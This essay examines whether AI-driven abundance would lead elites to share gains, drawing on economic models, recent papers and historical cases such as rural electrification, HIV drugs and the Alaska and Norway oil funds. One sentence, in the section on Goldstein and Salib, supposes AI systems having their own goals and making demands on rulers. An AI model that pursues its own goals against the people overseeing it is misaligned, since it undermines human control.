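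The result helps explain why the Spanish workers who feared displacement preferred slowing technology to receiving compensation. It also suggests ways to design a sharing policy. If the policy pays everyone the same amount from the first day, each voter knows what they will receive, whatever happens to their job. A trial in one region would show who gains and who loses before the rest of the country has to decide.

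### Argument, bargain or pressure

Elites often supply broad benefits. British landowners let industry grow, Argentine landowners encouraged railways, and leaders who need many supporters have a reason to provide health care and electricity. People in power resist redistributive abundance when they expect to lose from it, so advocates need to find out whether elites expect to lose, and how much.

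Arguments should persuade people who would lose little or who overestimate their loss. If the ruler who expects survival to fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would in fact see it fall only to 0.8, adopting the innovation would bring 96 instead of 90, so a good briefing could change the decision. Many civil servants would lose little because they keep their jobs whoever governs, and so would legislators with safe seats and no ties to the companies concerned. Company heads may also lose little on questions such as cheap access.

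Bargaining suits cases where those in power correctly expect a moderate loss and would believe a guarantee. A company might accept a tax on future profits in return for stable rules, and a governing party might accept a public fund if the opposition agreed to share control of it. Advocates should look for guarantees that don't depend on goodwill, such as a constitutional rule or a payment in advance, but avoid any that give incumbents a permanent veto. These terms are negotiated directly with those in power, who will usually want evidence that the public would defend the deal.

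Pressure is necessary when the loss is large or when no guarantee is believable. It works by making refusal more dangerous. If the ruler's chance of surviving a refusal drops from 0.9 to just below 0.84, adopting becomes the better choice, even though the innovation still cuts the chance of survival to 0.7. Leaders with small coalitions are the hardest to move this way, because few citizens can threaten them. Pressure is probably also necessary for company owners who face a large tax, and it would have to come through the government.

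A campaign that weakens a secure government in general, without linking the threat to its decision about the innovation, could turn a willing government into a resistant one. In the table, a ruler with an advantage of 0.4 adopts the innovation, but one with an advantage of 0.2 blocks it. Bram's experiments give some support to this worry, since politicians in highly competitive districts were among the most willing to entrench their own side. Supporters of a campaign can reduce this risk by making clear that they will back the government if it shares the gains and vote against it only if it refuses.

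## Whether great abundance would weaken or strengthen that resistance

In the earlier example, the ruler who blocked an innovation turned down a gain of 20 per cent. People who expect a lot from advanced AI sometimes talk about a thousandfold gain. One prediction is that so much wealth would leave the powerful with little reason to fight over it. Another is that the powerful would no longer need anyone else once they had such AI, so everyone else would lose the means to claim a share.

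### Why a larger total might prevent a fight

In a 2018 talk, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the hopeful case that great abundance would weaken this resistance. He restated it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). "Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

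If the total grows enough, even a very unequal division leaves both parties far better off. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and is divided the same way, the party with the smaller share has 200 times what it had.

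Drexler measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. On that measure, taking everything instead of half is worth one doubling, however large the total, so growth alone doesn't make a grab less attractive. Drexler accepts this, but thinks most people would care much more about going from $100,000 to $200,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. Even without that assumption, growth means that someone whose grab fails has more to lose.

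Suppose each party has 1 now and can agree to take half of the future total, T. A party that tries to take everything gets T if it succeeds and falls back to 1 if it fails. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the attempt is worthwhile only if:

(1 − chance of failure) × ln T > ln (T ÷ 2)

This simplifies to a chance of failure below ln 2 ÷ ln T. That limit is 50 per cent if the total becomes 4 and about 10 per cent if it becomes 1,000, so an attempt with a 20 per cent chance of failure would make sense in the first case but not in the second. Drexler adds that a grab provokes opposition that a fair division wouldn't, so the chance of failure may well be high.

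### What could go wrong with the calculation

The result depends on what the parties value and what happens to the loser.

| What the party values | What failure leaves it with | Limit if the total is 4 | Limit if the total is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 1, as now | 50% | 10% |
| Wealth | A quarter of the new total | 50% | 50% |
| Only its share of the total | 1, as now | 67% | 50% |

In the second row, the loser also benefits from growth, so abundance doesn't discourage a grab. Disputes within a country are often more like this. A company that fights a tax on its profits and loses will usually pay the tax and keep the rest. If losing costs no more than giving in at the start, fighting is worth it whenever the possible saving exceeds the lobbying bill. Drexler's argument is therefore more convincing for rival governments with armies than for companies facing a tax.

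The third row describes someone who cares only about being ahead. Drexler accepts that the desire for status limits cooperation, but he thinks people could keep their relative positions while everyone became richer. In the talk, he imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poor had only orbital spacecraft. He considers the desire for power over others a harder problem. That desire is closer to the political replacement effect, in which rulers resist change because it might cost them their position.

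Rivals may also doubt that the other side will respect the division. If a party sees a one-in-five chance that its partner will break the agreement and leave it with 1, the limit for a total of 1,000 rises from 10 to 28 per cent. Drexler answers that countries could build defences strong enough to protect the weaker side without threatening the stronger, but he leaves the full argument for elsewhere. This is a large gap because the whole plan depends on such defences.

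Finally, the parties have to believe the forecast. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the total will be 1,000, and otherwise expects it to be 4, would try to take everything if the chance of failure were below 25 per cent. In 2018 Drexler complained that none of the technologies he considered realistic were credible to policymakers.

Even people who expect great abundance may not look far enough ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers a future in which the economy grows by 10 to 20 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but even at 20 per cent, a thousandfold increase takes about 38 years. In five years, the two parties' combined holdings would grow only from 2 to about 5, which puts the limit at 43 per cent. Drexler concedes that his argument needs the parties to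 face something like a single decision about the whole expansion, but a minister with an election in four years is more likely to face a series of small ones.

### Why automation might remove the reasons to share

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the pessimistic case. It argues that states and companies now invest in ordinary people because they need them. An educated worker pays more tax and earns a company more profit. If AI could do nearly all of that work, and also fight wars, the powerful would get no return from providing schools and good wages. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest.

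*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a state could stop depending on its people without anyone planning it. Governments need workers to tax, so they have a reason to keep them productive. They also need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and officials, who can question an order. But each government has a reason to automate these jobs, because rivals that do so may become richer or stronger. Each step may look sensible, and public services may even improve, while citizens lose their influence.

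People could therefore receive a good income from AI and still have no say in whether that income continues. Kulveit and colleagues warn that state redistribution could even speed up the loss of influence. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes depends on them, and this dependence reverses when citizens live on government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost economic power have to rely entirely on the state to look after their interests.

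The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) goes further in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, though he presents his scenario as an unlikely extreme. He points out that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent revolts and strikes. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food. In Carvalho's scenario, a rich family with capable robots wouldn't need anyone else, and AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it began. He cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduce unrest. He concludes that elites in this scenario would have no incentive to provide a basic income.

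In one of Carvalho's examples, a family converts its car factory to make robots for its own household. The robots grow the food and clean the house, so the family sells nothing and buys very little, which leaves almost no transactions to tax. But governments already tax land and buildings that nobody is selling, and could tax robots in the same way. It is less clear whether anyone could still make the family pay. Carvalho also doubts that abundance is inevitable, since output could shrink if most people had no income and stopped learning skills.

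These arguments give too little weight to votes. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet many democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because retired people vote. But workers also have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so the example doesn't show how a government would treat a whole population that nobody needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that gradual scenarios like these assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped while some important jobs still needed people, those people would keep some bargaining power.

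### What oil states can and can't tell us

Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on outside income, such as oil sales, instead of taxes on its people's work. These governments are the nearest existing example of rulers who don't need most of their citizens' labour, and they have behaved very differently from one another.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a year per person, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers decide how much to share based on the threats they see to their survival, and that fear of revolt helped produce generous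 welfare in most of the Gulf monarchies.

So a government can treat people well even when it doesn't need their work. But if it does so because it fears revolt, it may stop if AI also makes revolt impossible. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them once the fear has passed.

The institutions a country has before the money arrives also seem to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the usual example. A separate, economic version of the curse holds that oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, says that past experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support it. An advocate who uses the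 comparison should therefore make clear that it concerns rulers' incentives and doesn't predict that AI will damage other industries.

AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the problem better or worse. Private companies own most AI, so a government has to tax them or take them over before it can live on the revenue. But an oil state still needs some people to run its wells and protect its rulers, and AI might eventually do both.

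### The case that democracy would cope

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), reply that the pessimists neglect how democratic institutions act under pressure. If AI replaced most workers, nearly all voters, not just a poor minority, would demand redistribution to avoid starving, and politicians would have to respond. The payments would also give people money to spend, so businesses would still have a reason to make what people want.

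Two parts of the reply draw on theories covered earlier. Under selectorate theory, a leader who needs millions of votes would still find public goods the cheapest way to win them. The right to vote also makes promises to share more believable, because that right is hard to take away once the threat of revolution has passed. Goldstein and Salib admit they can't tell whether that threat will fall. Better surveillance would reduce it, but new technology might also give ordinary people access to powerful weapons. They add that AI systems might have their own goals and make demands on rulers too.

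They also reject the comparison with oil. The original theory of rentier states concerned income from abroad that took only a few people to collect, and it explicitly excluded income produced at home. They argue that a state taxing AI companies still depends on its citizens, because citizens own the companies and could refuse to pay or stop production. If a single company owned all the AI, a majority of voters could tax it heavily or take it over.

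This is a good objection to the claim that a state funded by AI would need nobody, but it doesn't show that the state would need most people. If five companies paid most of the tax, the government would have to listen to their owners. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership more widely, which would give more citizens this kind of power. But that assumes the first round of redistribution, which incumbents have most reason to resist, has already happened. American AI companies also sell their services around the world, so part of their profit is income from abroad, like oil revenue in the original theory.

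The claim that voters could easily take over a dominant company also seems too confident. Such a company would have money for lobbying and might supply the software that the government and army ran on. Dutch managers had far fewer resources when they defeated a governing party over takeover rules. But few subjects would attract more public attention than one company owning most of the economy, and business influence tends to weaken when voters pay attention.

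Goldstein and Salib also think human work might keep its value longer than pessimists expect. Some customers may prefer a human nurse or musician, and may spend more on such services as they grow richer. Even if AI could do everything better, companies might still hire people when the machines had more valuable things to do. Amodei doubts that this would protect wages if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, because even small costs of dealing with them could make hiring them not worthwhile.

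### How both predictions could be right

Abundance makes it cheaper to look after everyone, but the powerful also have less to fear from refusing as automation spreads. Whether they share depends on which of these changes is larger.

Suppose an elite owns 100 and could give everyone else a decent living for 10. If it cares only about expected wealth, it should pay if refusing would add more than 10 percentage points to its chance of losing everything. Now suppose the elite owns 10,000 and could give everyone a much better living for 50. It should pay if refusing would add more than half a percentage point to that chance. The public could therefore lose most of its power to threaten the elite and still receive the money. But if surveillance and robots reduced the added risk to a tenth of a percentage point, the elite would be better off paying nothing.

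This works only if the public asks for a particular standard of living. If it asks for a tenth of the elite's wealth, the cost rises from 10 to 1,000 as the elite grows richer, and the elite should still refuse unless the added danger exceeds 10 percentage points. Abundance therefore makes a guaranteed minimum easier to win, but not a fixed share. An advocate might win a decent income for everyone late in the transition, when the public has little power left, but would probably have to win a permanent share in the profits earlier.

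### When to seek an agreement

A promise to share later is risky because companies may grow rich enough to get it cancelled, and it is riskier still if the public is also losing its bargaining power. In his essay, Amodei tells billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they'll get "a bad version designed by a mob". But he also worries that democracy may stop working once the economy no longer needs most of the population. His warning would then lose its force, because the public could no longer impose a tax on them.

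Advocates who take this view should seek binding commitments while governments still need workers and taxpayers. Giving citizens shares from the start would give them something to defend and would also partly answer Kulveit and colleagues' worry about dependence on the state. But courts and police would still have to protect those shares, so a government that no longer feared its citizens could take the shares too.

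The hopeful view makes agreements among the powerful more important, but these also have to be made before the winner is known. In the example with a total of 1,000, a party with an even chance of winning everything would much prefer a guaranteed half, and it should accept half until it is about 90 per cent sure of winning. If the total were only 4, it would stop accepting once its chance passed 50 per cent. The prospect of abundance therefore keeps a deal possible for longer.

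*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar argument about the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. While nobody knows who will come out ahead, agreements tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to share future resources while both are unsure who would dominate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, includes power-sharing agreements among the solutions that can't be left for advanced AI to work out later.

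An early agreement risks committing people before they understand what they are agreeing to. Forethought suggests limiting the fraction of future resources that anyone can sign away, requiring the parties to show that they understand the terms, and allowing them to cancel agreements that were clearly misconceived from the start. Public schemes carry a similar risk. A law that promised every citizen $1,000 a year might seem generous now but absurdly small if the economy grew a hundredfold, so promising a percentage would be safer.

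Drexler expected serious negotiation to begin only after events had discredited ordinary planning, so he proposed that unofficial experts from different countries draft agreements in advance for governments to adopt at that point. But the events that make abundance believable may also reveal who is winning, so the best period for a deal could be short and may pass before most politicians notice it.

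Citizens now have leverage through their votes and their work, but forecasts of rapid AI progress have barely increased their support for a basic income. If a campaign waited for mass unemployment to change their minds, they might be keener to act but less able to force a decision, because many would no longer have work to withhold.

### What evidence would help

Both predictions are mostly theoretical, since no country has automated nearly all its work. The early effects of automation could still help show which is more accurate.

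| What researchers could watch | If abundance makes elites generous | If automation removes the reason to share |
|---|---|---|
| A region loses jobs to AI while tax revenue rises | Spending on schools and health holds up or grows | Spending falls, although the money is there |
| A government automates its policing | It keeps making concessions after unrest | It makes fewer concessions |
| Company owners come to expect much faster growth | They offer the public more without being threatened | Their offers change only when a tax or election threatens them |
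| AI income rises in a country without free elections | Public benefits rise even where revolt is very unlikely | Benefits rise only where rulers fear revolt |

The policing test may be the most practical, because researchers have already matched local unrest in China with purchases of facial-recognition technology. They could then check whether places that had bought it spent less on welfare after later protests. Places that buy more surveillance may already have harsher officials, so the comparison would need to follow the same places over time.

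Voluntary gifts are harder to interpret. Amodei reports that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. This fits the idea that very rich people care less about each extra dollar. But the founders made the pledge while voters could still tax them, and people who start a company with a public mission may be unusually generous. The founders also keep the power to choose who receives the money.

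Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By their figures, oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If company taxes in a democracy rose towards those levels while taxes on wages shrank, its government would be losing one of its reasons to listen to workers. Norway shows that this needn't lead to neglect, so a rising share from companies is better treated as an early warning than as proof of neglect. Cuts to school spending would be stronger evidence, but by the time they came, the public might have much less power to reverse them.

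## Historical cases of sharing the gains from technology and natural wealth

Many governments have had to decide who would benefit from a new technology or an oil field. The best-known cases differ in who resisted, who changed their minds first, what turned agreement into action, and who ended up better off.

### Power lines to American farms

The share of American farms with electricity rose from 3.2 per cent in 1925 to about 10 per cent in 1930, according to Kitchens and Fishback (2013), in *Flip the Switch*. Private utilities had made progress, but the Depression nearly ended it. EBSCO's *Rural Electrification Administration* puts the share at only 11 per cent in 1934. The companies argued that serving the countryside was unprofitable.

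Officials were won over to rural electrification first. In 1934 the engineer Morris Cooke sent the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, a plan which he noted would take twelve minutes to read. President Franklin Roosevelt had campaigned against the power companies in 1932, and in May 1935 he created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order, with Cooke in charge. Congress authorised a ten-year programme for it the following year.

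The REA at first hoped to lend to existing utilities. Private companies mostly stayed away because the agency insisted on low rates for customers. City-owned utilities were also reluctant. *The IOUs Showed Their Cards Early*, published by the cooperatives' own association, NRECA, says the city utilities' managers worried about higher rates and territorial disputes. Farmers' cooperatives ended up with 90 per cent of the money.

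The REA therefore had to persuade farmers after the government had decided. Many distrusted cooperatives because dairy cooperatives had failed in the 1920s. REA staff went to local farm meetings and explained how to map a line and apply for a loan. Utilities sent people to the same meetings to ask alarming questions about what members would owe if the cooperative defaulted. Members risked only a $5 fee, but Kitchens and Fishback report that the scare delayed some cooperatives and prevented others.

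A farmer's support mattered more here than a vote would have. A typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers. Repaying that over 25 years at 3 per cent cost each customer roughly $16 a year, before any charge for electricity. If only 400 had joined, each would have owed about $33 a year, and the REA might have refused the loan.

By 1940, loans from the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) had connected more than 956,000 farms, more than doubling the number with electricity since 1935. More than 90 per cent of farms had electricity by 1950, though some would have got it anyway as the economy recovered from the Depression. REA engineers had cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850, and borrowers repaid nearly all the loans. Kitchens and Fishback compared changes within counties during the 1930s and found that the loans raised crop output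 and helped to prevent a fall in land values, but had much smaller effects outside farming. Farms near the existing grid got power first because their projects were more likely to pay for themselves. Supporting land values also helps owners more than tenants.

The cooperatives formed a national association in 1942. Two years later, Congress cut the interest rate on REA loans to 2 per cent, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that new policies create a new politics. A policy gives some people a benefit to defend, and sometimes an organisation to defend it with, which changes the politics of later decisions.

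### New wheat and rice

Few ordinary people campaigned for the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through much of Asia and Latin America. It began in 1943, when the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government set up a research programme in Mexico. Norman Borlaug, an agronomist in the programme, bred short wheat that could carry a heavy head of grain without falling over. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations founded a rice institute in the Philippines.

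In India, advocates of new wheat seed had to win over ministers and their advisers. Chidambaram Subramaniam, who became agriculture minister in 1964, wanted to import the seed and guarantee farmers a good price. The finance ministry disliked the cost, and critics on the left expected large farmers to take most of the gains. Then the rains failed two years running, and US President Lyndon Johnson released food aid only in small amounts to press India to reform its farming. India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

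Farmers also had to be persuaded, mostly by example. Officials planted demonstration plots on ordinary farms, where neighbours could see the harvest. The programme also threatened few powerful people. Landowners could use the seed, and the government wanted to stop depending on American grain.

The critics were partly right about who would gain. The political scientist Francine Frankel visited five Indian districts in 1969, and argued in *India's Green Revolution* (1971) that farmers with enough land to pay for wells and fertiliser had done best, while many smallholders and tenants had fallen behind. Over time more smallholders adopted the new seed, and people who bought their food gained from lower prices. In *Science* in 2003, Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated that crop prices in 2000 would have been 35 to 66 per cent higher without the new varieties, though this estimate depends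 on the assumptions in their model of the world food market. Sub-Saharan Africa gained much less at first, partly because breeders had concentrated on irrigated wheat and rice.

A small group of foundations and officials spread a very large benefit with hardly any public campaign. City workers got cheap food without being consulted. But tenants had little say in the design, and more pressure from them might have produced cheaper credit or better protection from eviction. We can't tell from this history, because no Indian state had well-organised tenants but was otherwise the same as the rest.

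### HIV medicines

From 1996, doctors could control HIV with a combination of three drugs, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per person a year. Most of the people who needed treatment lived in countries far too poor to pay that. South Africa passed a law in 1997 that would have let it import cheaper medicines. Drug companies, eventually 39 of them, sued to block the law, and the US government pressed South Africa to back down.

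In December 1998 Zackie Achmat and other South African activists founded the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC). It taught its members the science and the law, organised marches and later joined the court case on the government's side. In June 1999 American activists disrupted Vice-President Al Gore's first appearances as a presidential candidate. The US government softened its position within months.

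Protest alone could not have made the drugs affordable, because someone had to make them cheaply. Indian law then allowed companies to copy medicines patented elsewhere. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per person a year. After that, the public could see how far the price of the patented drugs was above the cost of production. The 39 companies dropped their case in April.

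TAC's next opponent was the South African government. President Thabo Mbeki publicly questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his health minister held back treatment. TAC went to court, and in July 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide a drug that reduces the risk of mothers infecting their babies. A national treatment plan followed in 2003. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that the government's delays had led to more than 330,000 deaths. Better briefings were unlikely to change Mbeki's mind, since he already had ready access to the evidence, but the court order and the marches changed government policy without persuading him.

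American funding came about more quietly. President George W. Bush asked a few advisers, including the scientist Anthony Fauci, to design a large treatment programme, and evangelical leaders supported it. In January 2003 he announced $15 billion over five years for what became the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). He said in his speech that the price of treatment had fallen from $12,000 a year to under $300. A million dollars could therefore pay for a year's treatment for more than 3,300 people, up from 83 at the old price. Activists and generic manufacturers had made the programme affordable enough for Bush to propose, though he had never needed them to persuade him that AIDS was terrible.

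By the end of 2024, about 31 million people worldwide were receiving HIV treatment, and a standard combination cost less than $45 a year. Persuading the public and persuading officials both mattered, at different points. How much the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC) contributed to the fall in price is unclear, since Cipla might have made its offer anyway, but the companies probably would not have dropped the lawsuit so soon without the bad publicity.

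### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the late 1990s European campaigners won a fight against genetically modified (GM) food but obtained few of the technology's benefits for anyone. GM soya began arriving from the United States in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Many Europeans had just learned not to trust official assurances about food. Groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the imports, and newspapers took up the story.

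Supermarkets acted before most governments. By 1999 the main British chains were removing genetically modified (GM) ingredients from their own-brand products, since keeping them risked losing customers for little benefit. In June of that year, five countries, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the rules changed. The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban GM cultivation without proving a risk, and many have. Europe grows little GM maize, most of it in Spain.

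The first GM crops offered consumers very little. They resisted insects or weedkiller, which helped farmers and the firms that sold the seed. One exception was a tomato purée that went on sale in Britain in 1996. It carried a clear label, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well until the wider controversy over GM food led shops to stop selling it. This case suggests, but doesn't prove, that some shoppers would have accepted the technology if they had received a visible share of the savings.

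Opponents of the crops would say they got the caution and the right to choose that they wanted. Those are benefits, but not a share in higher output. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed animals, so farmers in Brazil and the United States earn money from a technology that most European farmers can't use. As with other policies, a divided public found it easier to veto something than to design it. The campaign had no proposal for cheaper seed or public ownership of patents, and few people had a reason to draft one once supermarkets and governments had rejected the crops.

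### Two oil funds

Norway and Alaska both found oil in the late 1960s, and both now have large public funds. Norwegian politicians and officials designed theirs mostly among themselves. In 1971 a parliamentary committee set out ten principles, later known as the ten oil commandments, for making the oil benefit the whole nation. Parliament created a state oil company the next year, and a special tax followed in 1975. The oil companies disliked the tax, but oil prices had risen so far that most of them stayed. They now pay 78 per cent tax on their profits from oil and gas production.

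An official committee led by the central banker Hermod Skånland proposed the savings fund in 1983, parliament passed the law in 1990, and the government made its first deposit in 1996. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline on how much of the fund to spend each year, which was 4 per cent until 2017 and has been 3 per cent since. By late 2025 the fund held about 20 trillion kroner, roughly $2 trillion. It pays for around a quarter of the government's budget, so Norwegians benefit through hospitals, pensions and schools rather than direct payments.

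Voters put pressure on this arrangement. The Progress Party campaigned for spending more of the oil money at home and became the second-largest party in 2005. It took the finance ministry when it joined the government in 2013, but its own minister later lowered the guideline to 3 per cent. No constitutional clause protects the fund, so any parliamentary majority could spend much more. Norway already had capable civil servants and competitive elections when it discovered oil, and other countries can't easily copy those.

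Alaska's fund had a single persistent advocate, Jay Hammond. In *Diapering the Devil*, published after his death, Hammond (2012) describes how he first tried the idea in the 1960s, as manager of a small fishing district in Bristol Bay. Outsiders took home 97 per cent of the earnings from fishing there. Hammond proposed a 3 per cent tax on the catch to finance a fund in which every resident would own shares. Voters rejected the tax twice, although outsiders would have paid nearly all of it. They accepted it only when he dropped the shares and offered to abolish residential property taxes instead.

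As governor from 1974, he toured the state to promote a similar fund for oil money, and remembered the response as "derision or a massive yawn". Legislators were more receptive to saving, because voters felt the state had little to show for the $900 million it had quickly spent from a 1969 sale of oil leases. In 1976 the state House approved a constitutional amendment by 36 votes to 1. The Senate removed oil taxes from the money going to the fund, leaving at least 25 per cent of royalties and similar income, and passed the amendment by 18 to 1. Cole points out in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that no oil had yet flowed through the new pipeline, and that it is easier to give up money that hasn't arrived.

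Alaska voters approved the Permanent Fund amendment in November 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Proposition 2, Permanent Fund Amendment (1976)*. The amendment sent the fund's earnings to the general budget unless a later law changed that. It didn't include a yearly payment, though people often describe the vote as one for the payment. In KTOO's *Alaska, Inc*, Cliff Groh, who has written a history of the fund, says cash payments were only one of many ideas being discussed, along with dams and day-care centres.

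The dividend came from a struggle among politicians. Most legislators opposed it. Hammond threatened to call them back for a special session on the day they adjourned if they didn't let the bill reach a vote, and to cut the favourite projects of those who kept it in committee from the budget. The bill passed in 1980 and gave adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since 1959. Two newcomers sued. Hammond opposed the lawsuit, but the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1982. Because of the lawsuit, the legislature replaced the scheme with equal payments for everyone who had lived in Alaska for six months, starting with $1,000 each. This change did the most to make the benefit widely shared.

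Hammond is describing his own achievements, and he may have exaggerated both the apathy and his threats. But the votes and the amendment's text support the main point, that the public approved the savings fund and politicians then added the dividend. Nearly every resident has gained, and Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, finds that the payments have reduced poverty, although nobody designed them as a programme for the poor.

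### Alaska's dividend as a test of policy feedback

Hammond was counting on policy feedback. He wanted the dividend to create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop politicians from raiding the fund. He also wanted people to receive an actual cheque. An earlier law had given Alaskans a $150 credit against their income tax, paid for by a higher tax on natural gas, and he later found that almost no one remembered it.

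The plan worked for more than thirty years. In 1999 the governor, most legislators and much of the business community backed a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, which would have reduced the dividend. Voters rejected it in an advisory ballot by 83 per cent to 17, and the politicians dropped the proposal. The vote shows that the public can defend a benefit even when most of a state's leaders want to reduce it.

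In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Alaska Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend. The Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016) called this the first cut ever, and noted that it challenged the usual lesson that paying a dividend creates the political support that protects it. The next year the state Supreme Court held that the amount depends on what the legislature appropriates, regardless of the legal formula, and legislators haven't followed the formula since.

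The table compares what Alaskans received with what they would have received under the formula. The payment figures come from state records, the 2017 formula estimate from Alaska Public Media (2017), and the later estimates from budget proposals by the Alaska Governor's Office.

| Year | Dividend paid | Under the formula | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 | 100% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | About $2,350 | 47% |
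| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,892 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | About $3,650 | 33% |

Alaska's 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The 2026 payment includes $200 for energy costs.

The militant ring has failed to protect the formula, but it has done better at protecting the dollar amount. From 2016 to 2026 the dividend averaged about $1,450, compared with about $1,380 over the previous eleven years (nearly $1,490 including a special rebate in 2008). Rising prices reduced what it could buy, but the payment never disappeared. The formula would have given Alaskans a share of a growing fund, which held $86.8 billion in April 2026. Instead, they have kept something closer to a minimum payment of about $1,000. This fits the earlier prediction that a guaranteed amount is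 easier to keep than a percentage.

The law partly explains the difference between 1999 and 2016. The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and the governor can cut a budget item but can't increase one. Walker could therefore halve the payment on his own, and overriding him would have taken three-quarters of the legislature. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 governor's race after promising $6,700 per person. He proposed full dividends, but he needed legislators to pass them, and they mostly didn't.

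The state also needed the money more. The fund has replaced oil as the state's main source of revenue, and Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980. Paying $3,892 to each of more than 600,000 people in 2025 would have cost over $2.3 billion, in a budget of $5.9 billion. Many recipients also use public schools and roads, which gave them reasons to accept a smaller cheque. By 2025 the size of the dividend was no longer contentious among the budget negotiators, according to Alaska Public Media (2025).

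The alternative to cutting the dividend was a tax. In 2025 a family of four received about $11,600 less than the formula would have paid, which is 29 per cent of a $40,000 income but about 3 per cent of a $400,000 income. An income tax would have taken a larger share of income from richer families. Affluent Alaskans therefore had good reason to prefer the cut, and the recipients who lost the largest share of their income were the least likely to have lobbyists.

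Voters still have some influence. The dividend averaged about $2,060 in the election years 2022, 2024 and 2026, but about $1,140 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. This is at most weak evidence of voters' influence, because high oil prices explain much of the 2022 payment and the dividend was only $992 in 2020, also an election year. The dividend may also increase turnout. James, Rivera and Smith (2022), in *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout*, estimate that a 10 per cent larger dividend raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, though research on this question is mixed.

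When Walker ran for governor again in 2026, he proposed ending the dividend in return for a final payment of $10,000 to each recipient (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). An editorial in the Wrangell Sentinel explains that he would first have asked dividend applicants whether they agreed. Even the governor who had made the first cut thought he needed the recipients' consent, and a large sum to offer them, before abolishing the payment. He wasn't among the four candidates in November, but many other issues affected the election, so his absence is weak evidence of what voters thought of the plan.

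Feedback seems to be stronger when the people who benefit are organized and depend heavily on the benefit. Farmers in Punjab, who had prospered from the Green Revolution, came to rely on the government buying their wheat and rice at guaranteed prices. When India passed laws in 2020 that they thought would endanger these purchases, they camped outside Delhi for a year until the government repealed the laws. The farmers had unions, and many stood to lose most of their income, whereas few Alaskans live on the dividend. Their success also protected a way of farming that is draining the region's groundwater.

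The people PEPFAR keeps alive can't vote in American elections, so it has almost no constituency of beneficiaries to defend it. When the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025, many HIV services stopped, although a waiver soon allowed some treatment to resume. But that July, senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package of spending cuts. A programme can therefore survive for a time on the support of politicians who believe in it. Norway's fund has also lasted without making direct payments to citizens. Such payments look like one of several useful protections, and Alaska's experience suggests combining them with a rule that a single official can't override.

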